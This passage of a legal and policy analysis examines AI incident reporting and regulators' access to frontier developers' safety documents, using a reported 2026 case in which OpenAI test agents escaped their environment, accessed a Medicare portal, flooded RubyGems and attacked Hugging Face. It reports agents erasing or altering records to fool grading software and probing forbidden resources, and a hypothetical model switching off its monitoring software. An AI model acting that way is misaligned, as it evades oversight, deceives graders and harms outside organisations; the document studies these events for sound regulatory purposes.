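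The technical report of 26 August partly answered that question. Some agents had tried to erase or alter records of their work to fool the software that graded them, though OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool people. This makes the case for deception stronger than it looked at the hearing two weeks earlier. But the deception category also requires the deception to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part to prove.

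Even if SB 53 had applied, California would have learned very little from the required incident report. A developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. OpenAI would have had until 4 August to send the report, and by then it had already published a fuller account on its website.

Australia had no mandatory reporting system for incidents of this kind. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed non-public statistics in a portal run for Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the access, by emailing a publicly listed address.

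Europe's reporting channel probably explains part of the difference, since there was a form to fill in and an office to send it to. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI notified the Commission, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, whereas nobody in Australia had noticed the Medicare access.

Two other cases show the limits of the European channel, which relies on developers to notice incidents and report them. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads. A Commission spokesman confirmed that the AI Office knew about this but had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI did file a report on a German wiki that its agents had taken over, also in May. But outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, had discovered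 that case, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. It is not obvious whether the Hugging Face attack was one. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch examine this question in LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

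Lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems, such as medical devices, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly apply, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had nothing to report.

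The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice fill this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines give the example of a model that copies itself out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission has said it will enforce the Act according to its guidelines, and OpenAI signed the Code.

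The harder problem is that the Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI publicly released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Under both the Act and the Code, an incident counts even if a model led to it only indirectly. Bastians and Herbosch therefore argue that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act. They argue that OpenAI then had to report on the research model too, because a report that left out the model behind most of the attack would hardly be "relevant information".

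This argument is persuasive, but it depends on a coincidence. If Sol's agents had not taken part in the attack, or OpenAI had released Sol a week later, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads the Act more narrowly, as exempting testing before a model reaches the market. However, that exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that a Commission official has argued that the Act can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. No court has decided the question, but an agent that attacks a real company seems closer to a real-world test than to a laboratory one, even if nobody planned it that way.

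Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to clarify the scope of the reporting duty in new guidelines, which would also cover near misses that point to a material increase in risk. They also suggest treating companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. The RubyGems case shows why clearer rules would help. OpenAI may have read the duty narrowly in that case, but this is a guess because its reasons are not public.

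### What authorities asked for afterwards

After the attack became public, authorities began asking for records. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August and that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. California sent its subpoena in October. The AI Office made formal requests under the powers it had gained on 2 August.

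Congress had less success. By September its members had demanded important records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local. That month Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the FTC began its investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack probably did not prompt it.

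An Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in public on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who apologized. Kwon said OpenAI had waited to contact those affected because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had learned that it is better to give partial information early, and agreed that the government might never have discovered the access without OpenAI's email.

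OpenAI's correction of 28 July shows that early information can be wrong, but an authority can deal with a correction more easily than with a delay of several weeks. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, could have checked its systems in August without knowing exactly what the agents had been trying to do.

OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering. A government task force is investigating the breaches, and officials are examining whether OpenAI broke Australian law. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported on emails and texts that revealed delays and worries within the government.

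California is reconsidering its reporting rules. An executive order asks state agencies to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that would cover a loss of control like the one at OpenAI. LawAI proposes that developers report observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. The proposal would also let the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, and send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness.

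Such alerts could be valuable. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its past test runs, apparently because of the Hugging Face attack, and found its three cases. The earliest dated from April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If OpenAI had reported its late-May observations and an authority had passed on a warning, Anthropic might have searched its records weeks earlier.

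### Would the documents have warned a regulator?

In the Hugging Face case, at least some of the evidence existed before the attack. Two weeks before it, OpenAI had the 27 June alert and had decided to let the test continue. It opened the security incident six days before the attack. The company accepts that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond earlier.

A regulator would have needed the right records, though. The documents OpenAI prepared for Sol's release might not have covered a research model it never planned to release. A briefing from the leaders who handled the 5 July incident would have left out the message board, because they did not know about it. The regulator would have had to hear from the team that saw the agents' behaviour in May, or read the record of the June alert.

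If that team had noticed the forbidden internet access on 29 May, and the law had required OpenAI to report any escape from a test environment within 72 hours, a regulator would have known by 1 June. That was before the Medicare access and almost six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the regulator would have acted. OpenAI's own staff saw the June alert and thought it was safe to continue, and an official with less technical knowledge might have agreed.

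Other evidence existed only as raw data in June, so there were no written findings for a regulator to read. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to touch, and had sometimes been rewarded for it. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

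OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The company made this estimate itself, after it knew what to look for.

The outside review by METR and Redwood Research does not establish what OpenAI's managers knew. The reviewers agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated the problem. The review covered 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 July as the start of that period. Under either date, the review excluded the observations in late May, for which OpenAI's own account is the main public source.

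The Medicare and Anthropic cases are different because the developers appear to have found the incidents only when they searched old records. No risk assessment written before then could have described them. In the Medicare case, the government needed to see, in August, whatever OpenAI's staff wrote when they found the access.

A regulator could order a developer to carry out this kind of search, set a deadline, and require it to report incidents as it finds them. But a regulator could not do the search itself. By October OpenAI was using around 7,000 specialized chips to review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and had informed more than 100 organizations of incidents.

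## Legal obstacles to obtaining the documents

Suppose a legislature responds to the 2026 incidents by requiring every frontier developer to send a regulator its full risk assessment at least 30 days before releasing a model. The hypothetical developer from the earlier examples plans a release on 1 June 2027, so its assessment is due by 2 May. The assessment contains the test results, including the six trials in which the model switched off its monitoring software. It also describes the safeguards and their known weaknesses, and gives the staff's conclusion that the risk is low. Finally, it includes a six-page memo in which the company's lawyers estimate its liability if that conclusion is wrong.

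A developer that doesn't want to give regulators its internal safety documents may look for legal grounds to refuse. In the United States, a carefully written law could answer most of its objections. Objections to handing over internal memos would be the hardest to answer.

### Authority to make the demand

A US regulator can demand only what a statute allows. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency's demand for information is valid if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. A demand for one named document is definite and obviously relevant to safety, so the dispute would be about authority. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to the agency's reading, so relying on an inventive interpretation of an old law would be a considerable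 risk for a regulator.

The Federal Trade Commission probably comes closest among federal agencies to having the power to require these documents before release. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file special reports, and in January 2024 it used this power to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and three large technology companies about their investments and partnerships. It could also use it to ask a few developers for existing risk assessments. A permanent duty on every developer to submit documents before every release would look much more like new legislation, and a developer would argue that only Congress can create it.

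State offices have a similar problem. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot extend its right to summaries to cover the full text. New York's new office can write rules, but a developer could challenge a rule requiring full access by citing *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). In that case, the state's highest court struck down a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had made a policy choice that belonged to the legislature. The developer would also cite the RAISE Act's amendments, which removed the Attorney General's access to full safety protocols, as evidence that the legislature had considered and rejected full access.

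The remedy is simple to draft, if not to pass. The statute should name the document, the recipient and the deadline.

### Trade secrets as property

The developer's description of its safeguards is probably a trade secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its pesticides so that it could sell them. It objected when the agency planned to disclose some of that data and use it to assess competitors' products.

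The result depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from disclosing data marked this way. Monsanto relied on that promise, so breaking it could be a taking. From 1978, companies knew from the law that the agency might disclose health and safety data, so they had no claim over data they submitted after that. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block the disclosure.

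A new law should state who may read a risk assessment and when the regulator may publish any of it. If only officials read the assessment, the developer loses little, because a trade secret is valuable mainly while competitors don't know it.

Publication would be riskier for the government. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court said Monsanto had received a valuable benefit, a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, in exchange for its data. It refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a comparable benefit. A developer would argue that software is more like raisins than pesticides, though this would be harder to argue for a model that can break into well-defended networks.

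Recent law in the western states is more favourable to regulators. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report the reasons for large price increases, and it can publish their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The manufacturers claimed that any publication would be an unlawful taking of their property. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected this claim in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025). The manufacturers said they had marked more than 10,500 items as trade secrets by December 2023. Oregon had not published any of them.

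PhRMA (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that under this ruling a manufacturer can never bring a takings claim. That seems overstated, because Koh rejected only the claim that every publication would be a taking and left whether publishing a particular secret is a taking to depend on the facts.

### Public-records requests

A journalist or competitor could ask the regulator for a developer's safety documents, but Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) arose from a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each store had received in food stamp payments. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test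 and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

Developers keep their full assessments private, so a law that promises secrecy should satisfy both conditions. Safety documents may also count as "commercial". In 1983 the D.C. Circuit treated safety data on artificial eye lenses as commercial because manufacturers needed the data to get approval to sell the lenses.

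Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold a document but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act largely does, by making it a crime punishable by up to a year in prison for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. The Act does not cover state officials, so a state has to write its own rule. California and New York exempt developers' summaries from disclosure but would need to extend those exemptions to full assessments.

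Congress could give firmer protection through Exemption 3, which covers records that another statute requires agencies to withhold. A statute passed since late October 2009 qualifies only if it expressly cites Exemption 3. Drafters can easily make mistakes with such details, and New York's January bill contains a wrong section number.

### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. Officials usually need a warrant or the owner's consent to inspect the nonpublic areas of a business. *New York v. Burger* (1987) allows an exception for "closely regulated" industries if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, surprise inspections are necessary, and the statute limits inspectors' discretion about when, where and what they search.

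AI developers probably don't fall within the exception for closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels, although cities had long licensed them, and struck down an ordinance that let police read hotels' guest registers on the spot. Hotel owners who refused could be arrested immediately, and the Court said they must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand.

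The hypothetical law is much easier to defend because it doesn't involve inspecting the developer's office. The developer knows months ahead that it must file the assessment, and it can ask a court to review the demand before any penalty applies. To remove doubt about access to court review, the statute could give developers a short period, perhaps ten days, to object before a judge. If the regulator later wanted to search the developer's servers for other versions of the assessment, it would probably need a warrant.

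### Compelled speech

The developer could also argue that the demand violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Courts apply different tests to such claims. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to much commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.

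*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a test that is even easier for the government to meet. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that warning because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to preventing deception. The Court clarified the test's limits in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it ruled against a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics post a notice about free or low-cost services from the state, including abortion. The easier test did not apply because the notice concerned someone else's services and a controversial subject.

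Both cases were about messages to the public. A private filing seems less like forced speech, and companies already submit thousands of kinds of reports to governments. Koh argued that such reports should face strict scrutiny only if they make a company state a political or ideological view. That argument is not binding, because Oregon's law also survived under the tougher approach. The D.C. Circuit had already gone further in 2011, when it applied a very lenient test to reports that investment managers had to file with the securities regulator. That decision would help a federal regulator if a developer sued it in Washington.

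Confidentiality did not save a California law in the Ninth Circuit, however. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), that court applied strict scrutiny to reports in which online businesses had to assess how their services might harm children, although the state would have kept the reports confidential. The content of a report seems to matter more than its recipient. The court's later rulings fit this pattern, including a November 2026 decision on two climate laws that National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes:

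| Decision | What companies had to report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | Their opinion of how services might harm children | Probably unconstitutional |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | How social media companies define hate speech, disinformation and similar content | Probably unconstitutional |
| *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025) | Drug prices, costs and reasons for price increases | Constitutional |
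| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026) | Emissions from their own operations and purchased energy | Allowed for now |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026) | Emissions of suppliers and customers | Probably unconstitutional |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (2026) | Predictions of climate-related financial risk | Probably unconstitutional |

The figure of six trials out of 200 resembles measured emissions. The staff's conclusion that the risk is low is harder to classify because it is a prediction, like the climate-risk reports, but concerns the developer's own product. Koh noted that the reports in *NetChoice* had gone beyond companies' products to highly controversial public issues. The climate ruling also concerned reports for the public, which California wanted companies with revenue above $500 million to publish every two years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit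 Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). A court might be more tolerant of a prediction that only officials read.

A disclosure law would be safest from a forced-speech challenge if it asked for documents that the developer has already written for its own use. Courts regularly order companies to produce existing records without treating this as forced speech. A law that made the developer write a new analysis of how its model might harm society would be much easier to challenge. The regulator should also describe its purpose as preventing serious harm rather than informing consumers, since a private filing does not inform them.

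Koh classified Oregon's reports as commercial speech partly because they concerned drugs on the market. If the imagined law also covered models that a developer deploys internally and never intends to sell, the developer could argue that the assessment had no connection with any sale, and the state might have to defend the law under strict scrutiny.

### xAI's suit against California

The next important ruling will probably come from a case about AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). The company argued that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets and is too vague to follow.

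In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI model training disclosure law while xAI's challenge continued. He treated the summaries the law requires as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but not a likelihood, according to extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He also thought the law's list of topics made it clear enough.

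xAI's trade-secret claim was even weaker. Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had relied on generalizations about the industry and not shown how its own data differed from competitors', according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. A developer that objected to the hypothetical demand would also have to identify the secrets in its file, which would be easier if the court let it explain them in private.

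The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of the company and cited the decisions on drug prices and climate. One judge also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers still had to publish the summaries.

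This appeal decides only whether to suspend the law, but the court's reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A narrower ruling that objected only to publication might push states towards confidential filings. Regulators would then learn more than the public, but the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that people need the information themselves, as consumers and citizens.

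### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied the privilege to what employees at any level tell their company's lawyers so that the lawyers can advise the company. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, so if an engineer emails a lawyer about safety trials, the developer can withhold the email but must still hand over the trial results.

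Work-product protection, which Textron claimed for its tax spreadsheets, covers papers prepared for litigation and is less complete than attorney-client privilege. An opponent can sometimes get the factual parts of these papers by showing a substantial need for them. Courts hardly ever order a party to reveal its lawyers' opinions and strategy.

Most of the imagined file has neither protection. Safety staff wrote it to help managers decide on a release, and they would have written it even if nobody sued. Copying a lawyer on the drafts does not change that. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give customers who were suing it a security firm's report that the bank's law firm had commissioned. The court thought the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. Capital One had also shared the actual report with about 50 employees and four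 regulators.

A developer might put its lawyers in charge of the whole assessment so that it can claim privilege, which could work in some courts. The D.C. Circuit held in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014) that a defence contractor's internal investigation into alleged fraud was privileged because obtaining legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even though the contractor had carried it out under a compliance programme that federal rules required. The Ninth Circuit generally requires legal advice to be the primary purpose, which is harder for a developer to prove. A law giving regulators access could prevent most disputes by requiring technical staff to write the assessment for the release decision and to keep legal advice in a separate document.

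The six-page memo would then be the only privileged part. Courts are reluctant to read a general power to demand documents as overriding privilege. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court held that even the IRS's summons power was subject to the privilege. So on 2 May the developer would send everything else and tell the regulator that it had withheld a memo.

Withholding the lawyers' memo from a regulator may be acceptable, because a regulator that has the test results, the safeguard weaknesses and the employee's objection can judge the model without knowing what the lawyers think a court would do. But the memo could be revealing if it records what the company's leaders knew when they approved the release.

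### How sharing the memo can expose it

Suppose the regulator asks to see the memo, and the developer agrees because the memo shows that managers took the six trials seriously. Then, in September 2027, one of the developer's AI agents damages a hospital's computer systems. The hospital sues, and its lawyers ask for everything the developer gave the regulator.

In most federal courts the developer would have to give the hospital the memo, because voluntarily showing a privileged communication to an outsider normally ends the privilege against everyone. The hospital could then read the lawyers' estimate of how likely the hospital was to win. The regulator's duty of secrecy does not help the developer, because the hospital is asking for the developer's own copy.

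Selective waiver would avoid this result by letting a company show a privileged document to a regulator and still keep it from others. The Eighth Circuit adopted this rule in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978) because it feared that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate their own conduct. Most other federal appeals courts have rejected it.

The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) that a lawyer had given up the privilege over documents by handing them to federal prosecutors. The case grew out of a long dispute over the rights to Superman. The lawyer, who represented the heirs of Superman's creators, believed that someone had stolen the documents from his office and sent them to DC Comics, and he asked the prosecutors to investigate. They subpoenaed the documents and promised not to give them to private parties unless a law or court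 order required it. After he handed them over, DC Comics demanded them in its lawsuit.

The judges reasoned that the privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers. A client who later shows a record of the conversation to the government has already spoken frankly, so protecting the document serves the different purpose of encouraging cooperation with officials. The court left it to Congress to decide whether that purpose deserved a new privilege, and the prosecutors could not create one by promising secrecy.

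*In re Qwest Communications* (2006) shows how large the problem can be. Qwest, a telephone company under investigation for its accounting, gave federal agencies about 220,000 pages of privileged documents under confidentiality agreements and held back another 390,000. Investors who were suing the company then obtained the 220,000 pages.

One fairness argument against selective waiver is that it would let a company show favourable legal advice to the regulator and then hide it from the people the company harmed. The opposing argument is that those people wouldn't see the advice if the company refused to cooperate with the regulator, so selective waiver would leave them no worse off than a refusal would, and the regulator would learn more. This seems a good reason for a legislature to adopt selective waiver for a safety regulator, even if the courts were right not to create it themselves.

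Work-product protection is somewhat harder to lose, because a company usually loses it only by showing the material to an adversary or making it likely that an adversary will get it. A regulator that can impose fines is probably an adversary, like the agency in the MIT case. But the Second Circuit, which covers New York, declined in *In re Steinhardt Partners* (1993) to rule out protection for companies that have an explicit confidentiality agreement with an agency.

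Letting an official read a memo on the developer's premises without taking a copy protects it less than it appears to, because the developer has still disclosed it. In 2017 a federal court in Florida held that a law firm had waived protection for its interview notes by describing them aloud to the securities regulator.

Giving a regulator privileged documents is safer for the developer under a compulsory demand than in response to an informal request, because courts generally don't treat compelled disclosure as a waiver of privilege if the company objected first. The lawyer in *Pacific Pictures* could not rely on this rule because he had invited the investigation and had not objected to the subpoena. A developer that wants to be open with the regulator may therefore have to state on the record that it is not cooperating voluntarily.

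Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which Congress enacted in 2008, a company that shows one privileged document to a federal agency does not usually lose protection for every other document on the same subject. The rule's drafters considered a selective-waiver provision but left it out of their proposal.

### What Congress did for banks

Bank examiners face the same problem, since a bank's lawyers have usually written about the legal risks that examiners want to understand. Congress solved it in 2006 with a provision now in 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x). A bank that submits information to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor or a foreign banking authority in the course of supervision does not waive any privilege it could claim against anyone else.

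Under a law for AI similar to section 1828(x), the developer could give the regulator the six-page memo on 2 May and still refuse to give it to the hospital in September. The hospital could demand the test results, which were never privileged. Section 1828(x) does not stop an agency from using a document against the bank that supplied it, so the developer would still have to consider whether the memo might help the regulator fine it.

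A law on AI should name every body that might receive a developer's safety documents, including the testing institutes, state offices and any outside reviewer who reports to the regulator. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in 2011, Congress had not added it to the list of recipients in section 1828(x), and banks worried that giving it privileged documents would expose them to private lawsuits. The bureau tried to reassure them with its own guidance and then a regulation, and Congress added it to the statute in December 2012.

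A selective-waiver law should also be federal. A state can change the privilege rules in its own courts, but federal courts apply federal privilege rules to federal claims. If New York passed a selective-waiver law and investors sued the developer under federal securities law, the judge could ignore New York's rule. Section 1828(x) covers privileges under both federal and state law.

Congress has used the approach outside banking. A 2015 law lets companies share certain information about cyber threats with the federal government without waiving privilege. A 2022 law on cyber incidents goes further by keeping the mandatory reports themselves out of lawsuits. Extending that stronger protection to risk assessments would be a mistake, because the hospital could then lose access to ordinary evidence it can get today.

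### Privilege and self-incrimination in Europe

Article 91 of the AI Act gives the European Commission clear authority to demand documents, at least about models on the market. Article 78 covers confidentiality. The main remaining questions are whether a developer can withhold a memo from its lawyers and whether it must provide evidence against itself.

Legal privilege may protect the memo less in Brussels than in New York. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v. Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that privilege did not cover two emails between a manager and the company's in-house lawyer, which officials had copied during a 2003 inspection in a competition case. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar and had professional duties of independence, but the Court thought an employee could not be as independent of his employer as an outside lawyer.

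Under an earlier ruling, *AM & S Europe v. Commission* (1982), the outside lawyer must also be entitled to practise in an EU country, and the advice must relate to the client's rights of defence. The Commission could argue that the memo has no protection if the developer's own lawyers in San Francisco or an American law firm wrote it, so a cautious developer would use a European law firm.

In the other main case, *Orkem v. Commission* (1989), the Commission sent questions to a chemical company it suspected of belonging to a cartel. The Court held that a company must answer questions of fact and hand over existing documents, even if they help to prove that it broke the rules. But the company need not give answers that amount to admitting the breach, because the Commission has to prove that itself.

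Under *Orkem*, the developer has no grounds to withhold its risk assessment, because the document already exists. The Commission could also ask how many trials the staff ran and who approved the release, but the developer might refuse to answer a question such as "Why did you release a model that you knew was unsafe?" Careful wording of the questions should avoid that problem. In the United States the developer would have even less protection, because companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination.

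*Akzo*, *AM & S* and *Orkem* are competition law cases, and no court has decided whether they apply to the AI Act. Judges may well apply them, since the Commission investigates and fines companies under both sets of rules. But judges might also give companies more protection than those cases do. In a 2022 tax case, the Court of Justice relied on the right to private communications in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and treated the confidentiality of legal advice as important even outside litigation. That case did not overturn *Akzo*, but a developer would certainly cite it.

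### When two countries want the same file

If the developer gives the Commission the memo containing in-house legal advice, the hospital's American lawyers may argue that the developer has waived privilege at home. The developer's best answer is that the Commission compelled the disclosure, so it should object formally in Brussels even if it expects to lose there.

The law in one jurisdiction sometimes forbids disclosures that another requires. The invented developer's file might include results from CAISI's classified tests, which it cannot lawfully send to Brussels. The developer might also need a licence to send technical details of an export-controlled model out of the US. The Code of Practice lets signatories redact classified results, but Article 91 also applies to developers that have not signed. In September, the White House only requested that companies let the US test new models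 first, so a developer that cited this as a reason to miss a legal deadline in Europe would probably still face a fine.

A French "blocking statute" makes it a crime to send commercial or technical documents abroad as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through approved channels. The statute was causing problems for American courts long before regulators sought documents from AI developers. If California demanded a risk assessment from Mistral during an investigation, the company might have to risk a penalty in California for refusing or in France for complying.

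American courts do not treat foreign blocking statutes as a complete excuse for withholding documents. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), a lawsuit over a plane crash in Iowa, the Supreme Court held that an American court could order a French company to produce documents despite France's blocking statute. Judges should weigh factors including how important and specific the request is, where the documents came from, whether the information is available another way, and which country's interests would suffer more. A demand for one named assessment of a model on sale in California would do fairly well on these factors, but a demand for every email about the model would not.

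China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement body. It isn't clear that the rule covers a routine filing with a safety regulator, but a Chinese developer could use the uncertainty as a reason to delay. European privacy law can also restrict the transfer of users' conversations or employees' names, though a developer could usually remove these from an assessment without making it less useful.

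Regulators could avoid some of these conflicts by sharing the file themselves. Competition authorities already do something similar in merger cases, where companies often sign waivers that let authorities in different countries discuss their confidential information. A developer could likewise let the AI Office and an American regulator discuss its risk assessment. The developer would be unwise to include the lawyers' memo unless Congress extended the rule for banks, which already covers documents that a bank submits to a foreign supervisor.

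## What a developer gains and loses by disclosing

A legal power to demand documents is of little use to a regulator that does not know which documents a developer has. Whether the developer volunteers an unflattering assessment depends largely on what it expects to happen if it does. Economists have studied similar choices by sellers, polluters and taxpayers.

### When silence gives a developer away

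In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that a seller who knows the quality of a product may have to reveal it even when it is poor. Suppose five developers have each assessed the risk of their own model, and the ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the riskiest. They can show the assessment to the regulator or withhold it, but they cannot forge it. If all five withhold it, the regulator assumes that each model has the average risk, 3. The developers with ratings of 1 and 2 do better by disclosing, so they do. The regulator then knows that the remaining ratings are 3, 4 and 5, and assumes 4 for each. Now the developer with the 3 has a reason to disclose, and after it the developer with the 4. Only the developer with the 5 stays silent, and the regulator can work out its rating.

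Harbaugh and To describe a standard result that economists call unravelling, in which a firm has to disclose mediocre or even bad news because others will otherwise assume that the truth is worse. If this always happened, regulators would hardly need the power to demand safety documents.

Voluntary disclosure reveals each developer's risk only if disclosing has few drawbacks for the developer. Suppose five developers have risk ratings from 1 to 5, and the delay and legal risk of disclosing are as bad for each of them as 1.2 extra points of perceived risk. The developers rated 1 and 2 still disclose. Disclosing would lower the third developer's perceived risk by only one point, from 4 to 3, so it stays silent, as do the developers rated 4 and 5. The regulator treats all three silent developers as a 4, which is too harsh on the one rated 3 and too lenient on the one rated 5.

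The regulator must also know that each developer has an assessment to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* concludes that unravelling breaks down when the audience is unsure what the speaker knows. Suppose disclosure is free but half of all developers, whose models have an average risk of 3, never ran the test. The developers rated 4 and 5 can say nothing and hope to pass for developers without a result. The regulator's best estimate of a silent developer's risk is then about 3.4, so both gain by hiding their results.

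Because California's SB 53 sets no minimum number of assessments, officials who receive no summary cannot tell whether the developer ran no assessment or ran one and did not report it. A law could remove much of this doubt by requiring certain tests or a signed list of existing assessments.

Developers' own promises also let them withhold information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 50% for sharing information with governments and other companies, because its framework relies on words like "may" and "aim to". The developer "aims" to tell the authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety and telling them would help make frontier AI safer. If the developer says nothing, an official cannot tell whether it found no such risk or decided that telling the government wouldn't help.

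Whether more outside testing encourages developers to disclose depends on whether hiding information or disclosing it is burdensome. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when hiding information is burdensome, openness by one source can encourage openness by another. When disclosing it is burdensome, each source may rely on the others to disclose, and under some conditions a better outside source leaves the audience worse off. A developer that expects METR to report a problem anyway might see less reason to report it first. A regulator should therefore make disclosure easy and concealment burdensome, and not rely on additional reviewers alone.

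### Lower penalties for self-reporting

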